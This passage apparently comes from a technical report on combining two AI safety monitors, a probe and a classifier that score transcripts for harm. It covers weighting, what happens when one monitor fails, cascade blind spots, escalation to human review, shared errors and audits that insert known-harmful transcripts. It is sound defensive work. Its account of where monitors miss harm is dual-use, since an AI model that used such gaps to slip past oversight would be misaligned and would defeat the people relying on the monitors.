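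Operators can watch for changes in correlation without labels. For two standardized signals with correlation r, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − r), so a fall in correlation from 0.95 to 0.90 doubles the variance from 0.10 to 0.20. A thousand independent transcripts are enough to detect that change easily. The operator should standardize new scores with the original means and standard deviations, and check high-scoring transcripts separately. If the differences between the signals have grown, the operator needs new labelled data to refit the weights, because recalibrating the combined score will not be enough.

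### Split and concentrated weights when one monitor fails

If nobody knows which of two monitors will fail, splitting the weight between them limits the average damage. Suppose a failure changes one monitor's log-odds by *D*, and the two monitors are equally likely to fail. If their weights are w₁ and w₂, the average squared error in the combined score is D²(w₁² + w₂²)/2. This is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which ridge regression penalizes. For weights that add up to 1, the error is smallest when they are equal.

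The table illustrates this with a harmful transcript. Both monitors normally give the transcript log-odds of 4, but a monitor that fails gives −4.

| Weights | Both monitors work | First monitor fails | Second monitor fails | Average squared error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 98% | 50% | 50% | 16 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 98% | 4% | 96% | 26 |
| 1.5 and −0.5 | 98% | 0.03% | 99.97% | 80 |

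Whether equal weights catch more harm depends on the alarm threshold. At a threshold of 20%, equal weights catch the transcript whichever monitor fails, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 miss it if the first monitor fails. At 80%, equal weights miss it whichever monitor fails, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 catch it if the second monitor fails. Putting most of the weight on one monitor also makes sense if there is good evidence that it is much harder to fool.

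Another option is to raise an alarm whenever either monitor's score passes its own threshold. This catches the transcript in both cases, but if each monitor flags 0.1% of harmless transcripts, the two together flag up to 0.2%. Keeping the total at 0.1% may require stricter thresholds, and each monitor would then miss more harmful transcripts on its own.

In a cascade, nearly equal weights protect less against a miss by the probe than against a miss by the classifier. In Anthropic's system, the classifier runs on an exchange only if the probe's score is high enough. If the probe gives a harmful exchange 4 and the classifier wrongly gives it −4, the combined log-odds are 0.55 × 4 − 0.45 × 4 = 0.4, a probability of 60%. If the probe wrongly gives −4, the classifier never runs, so its weight of 0.45 has no effect. In the experiments of Cunningham and colleagues, a cascade of this kind beat the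 small classifier alone with about a hundredth of the compute. An operator could check for missed exchanges by also sending the classifier a small random sample of those the probe scored too low to pass on.

### When to ask a person

A disagreement needs a person's attention if it could change the decision. The operator can calculate the combined probability under several weightings that fit the data about equally well and check whether the results fall on both sides of the threshold. Suppose a review is worthwhile above a risk of 20%. In the earlier example with log-odds of 4 and 0, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gave 97% and the reverse gave 60%, so the case goes to review under either weighting. A moderate gap also doesn't matter if both monitors give strongly negative log-odds.

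If the first monitor gives 1 and the second −4, the same weightings give 62% and 3%. An even split gives 18%, which is just below the threshold and hides how much the estimate depends on the weighting. If the two unequal weightings are equally plausible, the average risk is about 33%, so a review is worthwhile. The reviewer's verdict is also a useful label, because the training data lacked this kind of transcript. When blocking an exchange would cause little disruption and the potential harm is severe, the operator can block it first and review it afterwards.

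Sending every disagreement to a person may be impractical with a large panel. In the first dataset of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right. On the other 681, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Reviewing all 681 would catch about 251 of the panel's 280 errors. Reviewing only the 503 on which at least two judges disagreed with the majority would catch about 213. Both would be a lot of work, but two monitors that nearly always agree would produce far fewer cases to review.

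Reviewing disagreements also misses shared errors. For the pairs of probes that Gorbett and colleagues tested, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the false claims that the more accurate probe accepted. To find the rest without labels, they propose presenting a claim and its opposite separately. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this check revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their outputs, depending on the dataset. An operator could ask a judge in separate prompts whether a transcript is harmful and whether it is harmless, but this would miss a judge that is consistently wrong.

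Reviewers can also look at agreed verdicts that were close calls. Ranking accepted claims by how near the less confident probe was to its threshold separated true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.77. Scores from the models' more accurate probes were better at finding the errors shared by a weaker type of probe, with an AUC of 0.90, although these probes were trained only to distinguish true from false claims. A detector trained on examples of shared errors reached an AUC of 0.82 on familiar data but only about 0.65 on new datasets. This suggests that money for checking agreed verdicts is better spent on a more accurate reader, human or AI, than on another monitor of similar quality.

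Randomly checking transcripts on which both monitors agree finds few shared misses when harm is rare. If one transcript in a thousand is harmful and both monitors miss 3.7% of the harmful ones, a random sample of 100,000 transcripts would contain about four shared misses. An operator can learn more by inserting 200 transcripts already known to be harmful, of which both monitors would miss about seven. However, the inserted transcripts have to resemble real misuse, or the result will be a poor estimate of how much real harm both monitors miss.
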